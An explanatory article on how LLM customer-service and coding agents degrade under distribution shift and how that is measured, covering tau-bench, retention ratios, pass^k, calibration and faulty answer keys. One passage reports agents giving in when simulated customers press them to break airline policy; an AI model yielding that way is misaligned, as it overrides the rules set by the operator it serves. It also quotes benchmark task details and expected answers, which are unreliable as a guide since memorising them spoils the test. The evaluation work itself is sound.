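# Brittleness of LLM-based conversational agents under distribution shift: documented failures and how they are measured

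## What distribution shift means for a conversational agent

A conversational agent is a program that talks with a user over several turns and may act on the user's behalf, for example by cancelling an order or rebooking a flight. Many now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An agent can do well in testing and much worse in use because customers write differently, ask about different things or use a different channel than in the tests. Machine-learning researchers call this difference in conditions a distribution shift. An agent is brittle if it loses much of its performance after a change that a competent human agent would handle with little or no loss.

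### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which is the prompts, tool definitions and control code around the model, makes it an agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) calls the scaffold the harness and describes it as the program that determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use and when it continues.

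A conversation begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the customer never sees. For a shop, it might contain the returns policy and a list of tools, which are ordinary software functions such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. The scaffold sends the model the system prompt and the conversation so far. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which names a function and fills in its arguments. The scaffold delivers the reply or runs the function, adds the customer's answer or the function's result to the record, and starts again by sending the model the longer record.

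*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents and treats each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent. The results support this distinction. Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, solved 63.5% of a set of software problems in one scaffold and 34.9% in another. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same problem also diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and led to different solutions, because everything the model writes becomes input to what it writes next. A small difference in a customer's opening message can change the rest of a conversation in the same way.

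### Changed inputs and changed answers

A distribution describes how often each possible case turns up. For an agent, a case consists of an input $x$, meaning all the text the model receives, and the right response $y$. The probability of a case splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. For a conversational agent, each distribution depends on two factors, how common each input is and how likely each response is to be the right one given that input. The two factors can change separately.

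In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. Suppose a shop has tested its agent on messages such as "I would like to return the kettle I bought last week", and a customer writes "kettle's knackered, want my money back". The wording is new, but the agent should still start a return.

In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks on day 20 to return a kettle sends exactly the message that customers sent last month, and the answer has gone from yes to no. Language itself can shift in this way too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives the case of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. (The textbooks also have label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes, as when a product recall turns most messages into return requests.)

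This distinction is less clear for an agent because the policy is usually part of the input. If the shop edits the returns window in the system prompt, the model's input changes too, and it now contains what the model needs to answer correctly. The danger is that nobody edits the prompt, or that the model's output follows patterns from training instead of the edited prompt.

An agent should keep behaving the same way under covariate shift but change its behaviour under concept shift. Tests that reword a request but keep the correct outcome fixed measure robustness to covariate shift, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when the company changes its rules.

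### Users, topics and interface

For a conversational agent, the distribution shifts worth tracking are changes in who the users are, what they ask about, and the interface through which the agent, users and tools communicate.

New users bring different dialects, ages and writing habits. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for measurable differences between the prompts used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples chosen for a task) and the prompts users send after deployment. They compared prompts across time periods, user groups, and places such as California and Tokyo. New topics also arise, as when a shop starts selling insurance or a phone company's customers all ask about a data breach. Researchers usually call this a change of domain, although "domain" has no precise definition,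 according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language systems handle new material.

Customers seldom notice when the database behind an agent changes format. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight database that lists departure, arrival, price and carrier on Monday. After an update, on Tuesday it lists the carrier first and uses a new date format. A human clerk would barely notice the change, but an agent that relies on the position of a field may give the wrong time.

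The channel between agent and customer can also change. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* moves 278 customer-service tasks from typed chat to simulated phone calls without changing the tasks, tools, policy or grading. Sierra's 2026 announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports that voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26 to 38% when callers had accents, background noise was present and callers interrupted. A newer xAI system reached 67% in April 2026. Comparing clean with noisy calls gives better evidence of brittleness than comparing chat with calls, because the model stays the same. Chat and calls ran on different models, so a gap between them could reflect the model as well as the channel.

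These changes often occur together. Older customers may phrase things differently and also ask about different products, so a performance gap between age groups does not by itself show that the wording caused it.

### Why "out of distribution" is hard to establish

Strictly, an input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. For most commercial models, nobody outside the developer can check whether it is. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 41, and training data was again one of the weak areas. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 26 and 32, even though both release their models' weights.

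California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, judged the early summaries broad and vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Readers can't tell from such a list whether a model was trained on, say, thousands of complaints in Nigerian English.

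Researchers who use the strict meaning of distribution shift can check for it in fewer models. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, had to limit its check that the test items were new to the models. It could include only models that had published training inventories or fully reproducible training and had learned from one particular public image collection.

Seegmiller and Preum control the fine-tuning data, because they cannot control the data the base model was originally trained on. They fine-tune one copy of the model on prompts from one group of users and another copy on prompts from the group they will test on, then compare the two. Both copies share the original training data, so those data cannot by themselves explain why one copy does better.

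Most studies of finished agents test the same agent under the original conditions and again under changed ones, then report the difference in scores. This shows only that the new conditions differ from the original test, not whether similar conditions appeared in the model's training data. For a company deciding whether to trust the original score, this comparison is arguably the one that matters.

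### τ-bench

Many of these comparisons use τ-bench as the original condition. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra to test customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each setting has a database, about a dozen tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

Each task starts with an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". A language model instructed to play the customer, called the user simulator, receives this text and opens the conversation. In the original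 version, the simulator was GPT-4.

The agent has the policy as its system prompt. At each turn it either writes to the customer or calls a tool, up to 30 actions in all. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The tools enforce some rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. The airline policy sets a baggage allowance for each membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

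When the customer ends the conversation, a program grades the agent pass or fail. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the single correct final state, and its messages must contain any information the customer needed. For Mei Davis, the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the replies must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. To ensure each task had only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity, but a later audit still found errors in 24 of the airline tasks. A pass does not guarantee good service, since an agent could issue the refund without asking the customer to confirm.

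This design suits the study of distribution shift because the correct final database stays the same when a researcher rewords the customer's request, renames a tool or replaces the simulator with a person.

τ-bench has changed since 2024. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, and the 2026 release corrected many of the older tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, while Sierra puts the best text agents of early 2026 at about 85% on the current set. Some of this rise may come from newer models having been trained on the tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for this reason, since it came out a month before τ-bench. If newer models were trained on the tasks, their scores could drop after rewording partly because memorised answers no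 longer help.

### Telling brittleness from other failures

A bad score after a change has several possible causes, and brittleness is only one of them.

An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to do the task. Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system prompt and ran the airline tasks again. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 10.8% to 9.6%. GPT-3.5 fell less because it had little success to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust. GPT-4o's drop is not brittleness either, because a human clerk without the policy would also get the baggage fees wrong. On the retail tasks, removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's success rate by only 4.4 points, which suggested to Yao and colleagues that it was relying mostly on common sense. Such an agent would struggle in a shop with unusual rules, even if it handled unusual phrasing well.

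A drop in performance after a change counts as brittleness only if the change leaves the job about as hard for a competent person. The 2026 release of the benchmark added a banking setting in which the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules. GPT-5.2 scored about 85% on the older settings but solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, performance still reached only 40%, so much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the change of topic.

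An agent's score can also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each, at two settings, on the same 500 problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one programming task, and found that results varied more between identical runs of one pairing than between different pairings.

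Conversation adds another source of noise because the simulated customer words things differently each time. GPT-4o solved more than 60% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was under 25%. If an agent succeeds once with the original wording and fails once with a paraphrase, that is little evidence that the paraphrase caused the failure. A drop in the success rate shows an effect of the paraphrase only if it is larger than repetition alone would produce.

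### Kinds of evidence

Perturbation experiments change one thing, such as the phrasing of a request or the names of a tool's fields, and keep the correct outcome the same. They can show that the change lowers performance, but not how often real customers or software updates make that change. Training experiments on logged prompts test whether what a model learns from one group of users carries over to another.

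Studies that replace simulated users with real people test whether benchmark scores hold for real customers, and for which ones. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Randomised trials assign people by chance to a chatbot or an alternative, so they can show whether using the chatbot left people better off. Reports from deployed systems, such as the New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but they rarely include the count of successful conversations needed to calculate a failure rate. Researchers have to test the same design change in at least two settings to learn whether it is a general remedy for brittleness.

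## How brittleness is measured

The simplest measure of brittleness is the absolute drop, which is an agent's success rate under the original conditions minus its success rate under the changed ones. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks with the original wording and 60% with new wording, the drop is 20 percentage points.

For this agent, 20 points is a quarter of its successes. For an agent that started at 40%, it would be half. The retention ratio takes the starting point into account by dividing success under the changed conditions, $S_1$, by success under the original conditions, $S_0$:

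$$\text{retention ratio} = \min\left(\frac{S_1}{S_0},\,1\right)$$

The first agent has a retention ratio of 0.75 and the second 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio to measure how well agents cope when requests are reworded, tools fail or data formats change.

The retention ratio is a poor guide for agents that rarely fail. If an agent's success rate falls from 98% to 96%, its retention ratio is 0.98, but its failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. Comparing failure rates is better for such agents.

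Capping the ratio at 1 counts every improvement as no change. Suppose a formal rewording takes an agent from 50% to 60%, and a slangy one takes it from 50% to 40%. The uncapped ratios, 1.2 and 0.8, average 1.0, which suggests that wording makes no difference. The capped ratios, 1.0 and 0.8, average 0.9, which suggests a mild weakness. Only the separate results show that the agent is quite sensitive to wording. An improvement can also indicate a problem with the test, such as a rewording that gives away part of the answer.

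The cap also makes chance variation look like brittleness. An agent unaffected by a change will still score slightly higher or lower on the second test by chance, and the cap removes only the increases. If the agent's true success rate is 80% on both tests and the two scores are independent, each based on 100 tasks, the capped ratio averages about 0.97. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the online leaderboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, lists 13 agents tested on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Nine have a ratio of 1.00 for changes to tool and data formats, but that column doesn't show which of the nine improved.

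### Averages over user groups

An agent's average success depends on whom it serves as well as how well it serves them. If group $g$ accounts for a share $w_g$ of conversations and the agent succeeds with that group at rate $s_g$, the average is

$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks for younger customers and 50% for older ones. If 90% of customers are younger, the average is $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 77\%$. If that share drops to 40%, the average falls to $0.4 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 50 = 62\%$, a retention ratio of 0.81, even though the agent serves each group as well as before. An engineer who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that a software update had broken the agent.

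Worst-group success, $\min_g s_g$, stays at 50% after the advertising, as it should, because the agent has not changed. It also falls if an update harms the worst-served group, even when the average rises. For example, if an update raises success with younger customers to 85% and lowers it with older customers to 40%, the average at the original mix rises from 77% to 80.5%, but worst-group success falls from 50% to 40%.

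The main weakness of worst-group success is that it can be misleadingly low when groups are small. If an agent serves ten groups equally well, with a true success rate of 80%, and each group is tested on 20 tasks, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 66% by chance alone. Dividing customers into more and smaller groups tends to lower the worst score further. The measure also isn't weighted by the number of people in the group, and it covers only groups that somebody has labeled.

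Most tests don't label customers who argue as a separate group. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, picked out 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. They used a language model to judge how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. That ratio is based on only 13 tasks, but an airline with unusually persistent customers would have more reason to care about it than about the overall score.

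*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft standard for banks under which an agent that misses a minimum safety requirement cannot receive a reliability certificate, however high its average performance. A certificate would cover only the stated operating conditions, and a new model or new tools could void it.

### Repeated attempts

Averages also hide how steadily an agent performs. If an agent has probability $p$ of completing a task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, then

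$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Researchers compute both for each task, then average over tasks. For a task with an 80% chance of success per attempt, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%.

Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is the better guide for customer service, where an action such as issuing a refund takes effect on the first attempt.

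Agents with the same average can differ greatly on pass^k, because the average does not show whether the failures fall on the same tasks each time. The table compares three imaginary agents. Its last column gives outcome consistency, a related measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 0.36 |
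| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Real agents fall between the first two rows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of problems on average in one scaffold, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the model had been equally likely to solve every problem, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5%. It must therefore solve some problems almost every time and others hardly ever.

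The standard estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the measured success rate to the power $k$ gives too high a figure on average, in this case 41%.

Outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which is greatest, at 0.25, when success is a coin flip. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, and the score is the average over $T$ tasks:

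$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is 0 for a coin-flip agent and 1 for an agent that gets the same result every time it repeats a task, even if it always fails. Rabanser and colleagues defend this by arguing that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage than unpredictable ones. A company could, for example, send those requests straight to its staff. Outcome consistency should still be reported alongside the success rate. On the Princeton leaderboard, an agent that completes 32.1% of tasks has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one that completes 78.5% has 0.50. A small number of runs also inflates the score. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, and at that number a coin-flip agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five flips sometimes come out nearly all the same.

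None of these measures can detect when an agent passes a task without solving it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. The 38% is slightly higher than GPT-4o's 2024 score on the airline tasks, and it is the do-nothing agent's pass^k for every value of $k$. Rewording the requests would not change that agent's results, so its retention ratio and outcome consistency would both be 1, the same as a perfectly robust agent's.

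### Aptitude and unreliability

Some tasks, such as writing a summary, earn a mark out of 100 instead of a pass or fail. To separate how good an agent can be from how much it varies, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran each instruction ten times and took percentiles of the ten scores:

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90} \qquad\qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

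Aptitude is roughly the score an agent gets on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between that and its score on a bad run. If ten runs score 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 80, 85, 90 and 90, the average is 72.5, the aptitude is 90 and the unreliability is 40.

Scoring an agent's best runs separately from its bad runs helps explain a fall in its average score, say from 90 to 60. If its best runs got worse, the agent probably lacks an ability that the new conditions demand. If its best runs are as good as before but its bad runs have become worse or more common, the fall fits brittleness better. Laban and colleagues found mostly the second pattern when users revealed their requirements over several turns.

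Percentiles work badly on pass-or-fail tasks, which made up four of the six kinds that Laban and colleagues tested. If a pass scores 100 and a fail scores 0, an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so only their average scores differ. Over many pass-or-fail instructions, mean unreliability is roughly the share of instructions that give mixed results.

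### Confidence as a warning of failure

A failure does less harm if the agent reports low confidence, because the scaffold can then pass the conversation to a person. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent to rate its confidence after it finishes a task, and they test these ratings in two ways.

Calibration measures whether the stated percentages are right on average. The researchers sort the $N$ results into bins by stated confidence. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ results, they take the gap between the mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and the actual success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

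$$\text{calibration} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

An agent that states 90% confidence on 100 tasks and completes 60 of them has a calibration of 0.7.

Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

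An agent can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose two agents each complete 70 tasks out of 100. Agent A states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its ratings are useless for deciding which conversations to check. Agent B states 95% confidence on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration is lower, at 0.875, but its discrimination is 1. A company could catch every failure if staff checked the conversations rated below 50%.

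The Brier score combines the two tests. It takes the squared difference between each stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Agent A scores 0.79, and agent B, which is more useful, scores 0.97. A real agent on the Princeton leaderboard resembles A, with a calibration of 0.82 and a discrimination of 0.52.

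An agent that is well calibrated in testing may not stay so under a distribution shift. If agent A keeps stating 70% confidence with new customers but succeeds with only half of them, its calibration falls from 1 to 0.8. Researchers therefore have to measure calibration again under the changed conditions to learn whether confidence can be used to predict brittleness. Even then, a confidence rating given after the task comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued. Discrimination scores for good agents are also based on few failures. The most successful agent on the leaderboard failed only about 22 of its 130 runs, and since each task was run five times, several of those failures are probably repeated failures on the same task.

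### Retained gain

The measures so far describe one agent under two sets of conditions. To judge whether an improvement to an agent carries over, researchers need four scores. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the success rates in the original and new settings before the improvement, and $S_0'$ and $S_1'$ the rates after it. Retained gain is the share of the improvement that remains in the new setting:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_1'-S_1}{S_0'-S_0}$$

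If extra training raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70% in the original setting and from 50% to 54% in a new one, the retained gain (the improvement in the new setting divided by the improvement in the original) is 4/10, or 0.4. The retention ratio (the success rate in the new setting divided by the rate in the original) falls from 0.83 to 0.77. By that ratio the training made the agent more brittle, even though it now succeeds more often in both settings. A company choosing between the old and new versions should therefore give more weight to the final success rates than to either measure.

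Retained gain can be negative, if the change does harm in the new setting, or greater than 1. It becomes meaningless when the original gain is small. A gain of 2 points, give or take 5, could be a loss, and dividing by it can produce almost any number.

### Sampling error

That kind of uncertainty affects every measure here, because each score comes from a limited set of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the benchmark is meant to represent. With one attempt at each of $n$ tasks and a success rate $s$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is

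$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two independent scores of about that size has a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}$, or 5.7 points, and a 95% margin of error 1.96 times as large, about 11 points. An agent could therefore score 80% on one set of 100 tasks and 70% on another without a real change in its ability. Cutting the margin to 5 points would require about 490 tasks in each condition, several times as many as τ-bench has in either setting.

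Running each task several times makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each task four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with running it once. Even unlimited runs would reduce the variance by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

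Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behavior being tested. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, in the same scaffold.

A common mistake is to count related results as independent. Twenty tasks with five paraphrases each give less information than 100 separate tasks, because an agent that cannot do a task will probably fail all five versions. Calculating the standard error from whole groups of related questions corrects this. When Miller did so for a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. The mistake may partly explain why published margins of error tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition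 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Perturbation experiments have an advantage here, because they can use the same tasks in both conditions. Hard tasks then pull both scores down together, and much of the variation cancels out of the difference. If the correlation between an agent's results on the original and changed versions is $r$, the standard error of the difference is

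$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_0^2+SE_1^2-2r\,SE_0\,SE_1}$$

where $SE_0$ and $SE_1$ are the standard errors of the two scores. With two standard errors of 4 points and a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 11 points to about 8.

Whether an agent is tested on the same tasks in both conditions can affect whether a drop in its score counts as evidence of brittleness. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 70 of 100 with new wording. If the two sets of tasks are different, the drop is 10 points with a margin of error of 12, which is compatible with no effect. If the tasks are the same, and 15 went from pass to fail while 5 went from fail to pass, the drop is still 10 points but the margin of error is about 9, so chance is a less plausible explanation. The second calculation requires the result of each task under both wordings, which a table of average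 scores does not provide.

Randomness in individual runs still affects paired comparisons. To measure this randomness, *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. The study also sets in advance the largest difference that will count as no difference. Robustness claims need such a threshold because a test with very few tasks will seldom find a significant drop, even in a brittle agent.

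### Faulty answer keys

Many of τ-bench's airline tasks had wrong answer keys, a problem that more tasks and better statistics cannot fix. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task against the airline's written policy. In one task, a customer with a delayed flight does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other tasks had instructions that were too vague, such as a customer with two credit cards on file asking to pay with "the credit card" when the key accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such faults limited success to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

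Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 airline tasks in which an audit had found errors and kept the other 26. The highest success rate on their leaderboard is 58.8% with all 50 tasks, according to Princeton, and 83.1% with the 26. Including the faulty tasks therefore made the best agents look much worse than they were.

Kirgis and colleagues carried out their own audit before they learned of the earlier one, and found 25 faulty tasks. The two teams agreed about 41 of the 50 tasks and both rejected 20. That is good evidence that most of the faults are real, though the nine disputed tasks show that judgement comes into it. (Language models were harsher judges. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.)

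When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had flagged, average pass^5 across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the removed tasks. Some of this rise follows from how they searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and they asked their language-model judges only whether a failed run deserved to pass. This search finds answer keys that are unfair to agents but misses tasks that are too generous, such as those an agent can pass by doing nothing. The corrected scores could therefore be somewhat too high.

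Correcting a benchmark's answer keys can change which model scores highest. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks instead of dropping them, and ran each model three times. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, which put GPT-5 ahead. With only 50 tasks, the gaps of six or seven points between the models could be due to chance, so the large rises in both scores are stronger evidence of the repairs' effect than the change in ranking.

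Faulty tasks affect each measure of brittleness differently. Suppose half the tasks are impossible to pass, and on the other half an agent's pass rate falls from 80% to 60% after a rewording. Its pass rate over all the tasks falls from 40% to 30%, so the faulty tasks halve the absolute drop from 20 points to 10, but the retention ratio is 0.75 either way. Faulty tasks also inflate outcome consistency, since an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it. They make calibration look worse, because an agent that solves a task and confidently reports success appears overconfident when the answer key marks it wrong. This fits what Rabanser and colleagues saw when they moved to the 26 tasks, where calibration improved for most agents while consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

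Repairing the tasks can shift retained gain even more. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before any action that changes the database. On the original tasks, it raised GPT-5's success by 17.3 points in the airline setting and lowered it by 0.6 in retail, a retained gain of about zero. On the repaired tasks, the gains were 3.1 and 1.6 points, a retained gain of about 0.5. Both gains on the repaired tasks are small enough to be noise, so the safest reading is that we can't tell from these data whether GPT-5's improvement carries over from one setting to the other.

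Removing faulty tasks also makes scores less precise because fewer tasks remain. With 26 tasks and one run of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent scores near 80% is about 22 percentage points. Comparing scores task by task and repeating runs reduce this margin, but a drop of a few points on this cleaner benchmark is still hard to distinguish from no drop.

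## Experiments that change the wording or course of a conversation

The most direct way to test for brittleness is to give an agent the same task twice, changing only the wording of the request or the course of the conversation. A drop in success is evidence of brittleness only if the change leaves the task itself the same, which can be hard to ensure.

### Paraphrases, faults and formats

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (April and May 2026). Each model attempted the 26 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short factual answer. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's answers right. Every model attempted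 every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the tasks, made tools fail, and changed the format of the data.

For the rewording, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. It was instructed to keep every piece of information. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewrite, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)", keeps the same meaning. Another begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and continues with a question about Paris, which gives away both facts the agent was supposed to work out.

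Rewriting can also lose information. In one airline example, which used heavier rewording than the main results, a customer with three checked bags mentions "a few bags", three in total, but doesn't say they are checked. An agent could reasonably take them for hand luggage. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore come from flawed paraphrases.

To simulate faults, the testing code interrupted 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. According to the published pseudocode, the code then retried each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$, so only about 2% of all calls would reach the agent as failures. An agent making ten calls per conversation would receive at least one failure in about one conversation out of five.

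For the format test, the airline's database returned the same facts in a different layout. A departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED", and the names of fields and tool parameters followed a different naming convention.

Under both faults and format changes, most models had retention ratios close to 1 on τ-bench and still high on GAIA. Few faults reached the models, which may partly explain these results. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they tested only a few of the changes an agent meets in use, and did not test redesigned databases or new tool versions.

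Sensitivity to paraphrase distinguished the models from one another. On τ-bench, most of the leading models performed almost as well when the wording changed, but several of them performed much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so it often chooses the right one even after a slight misreading. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

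Another possible explanation is that only the user simulator reads the task instruction in τ-bench, so a paraphrase reaches the agent only through the simulator's messages. The researchers told the simulator to keep the casual style, but it could still have smoothed out awkward phrasing. GAIA therefore tests sensitivity to wording more directly, though τ-bench is closer to what a customer-service agent does.

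GAIA's format test also changed the questions themselves by putting words in lower case, rewriting dates, and adding a stray "please" and "thank you". Models handled these changes better than the full paraphrases, which suggests that untidy text alone does little harm and that restructuring sentences does more.

The newest models handled paraphrases modestly better than the older ones. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few parts of reliability that clearly improved over the two years of releases, though overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy.

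### One instruction in several messages

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. Laban and colleagues simulated this in an experiment using complete instructions from existing tests. A language model split each instruction into single facts or requirements and rewrote each piece as a casual message. The first message always stated the overall goal, such as writing a particular function.

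To check that splitting an instruction had not lost information, the researchers joined the pieces into one message and gave it to a model ten times. They kept an instruction only if the joined version scored at least 80% as well as the original, and they applied the same test with the pieces in random order. Two of the researchers then read every split instruction. The final set had 90 to 120 instructions for each of six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, tool calls, school mathematics, table captions, and document summaries.

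In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The program graded every answer the tested model attempted and counted the best one. This favoured the split conversations, because a model that received the whole instruction had only one attempt.

All 15 models did much worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Pasting the same pieces into one message kept 95.1% of the original score, so the new wording can account for only a small part of the loss. Aptitude, the score on a good run, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

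On a set of more complex instructions, splitting each instruction across two messages lowered GPT-4o's aptitude from 100 to 87 and raised its unreliability from 19 to 49. Unreliability was still about 30 with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user.

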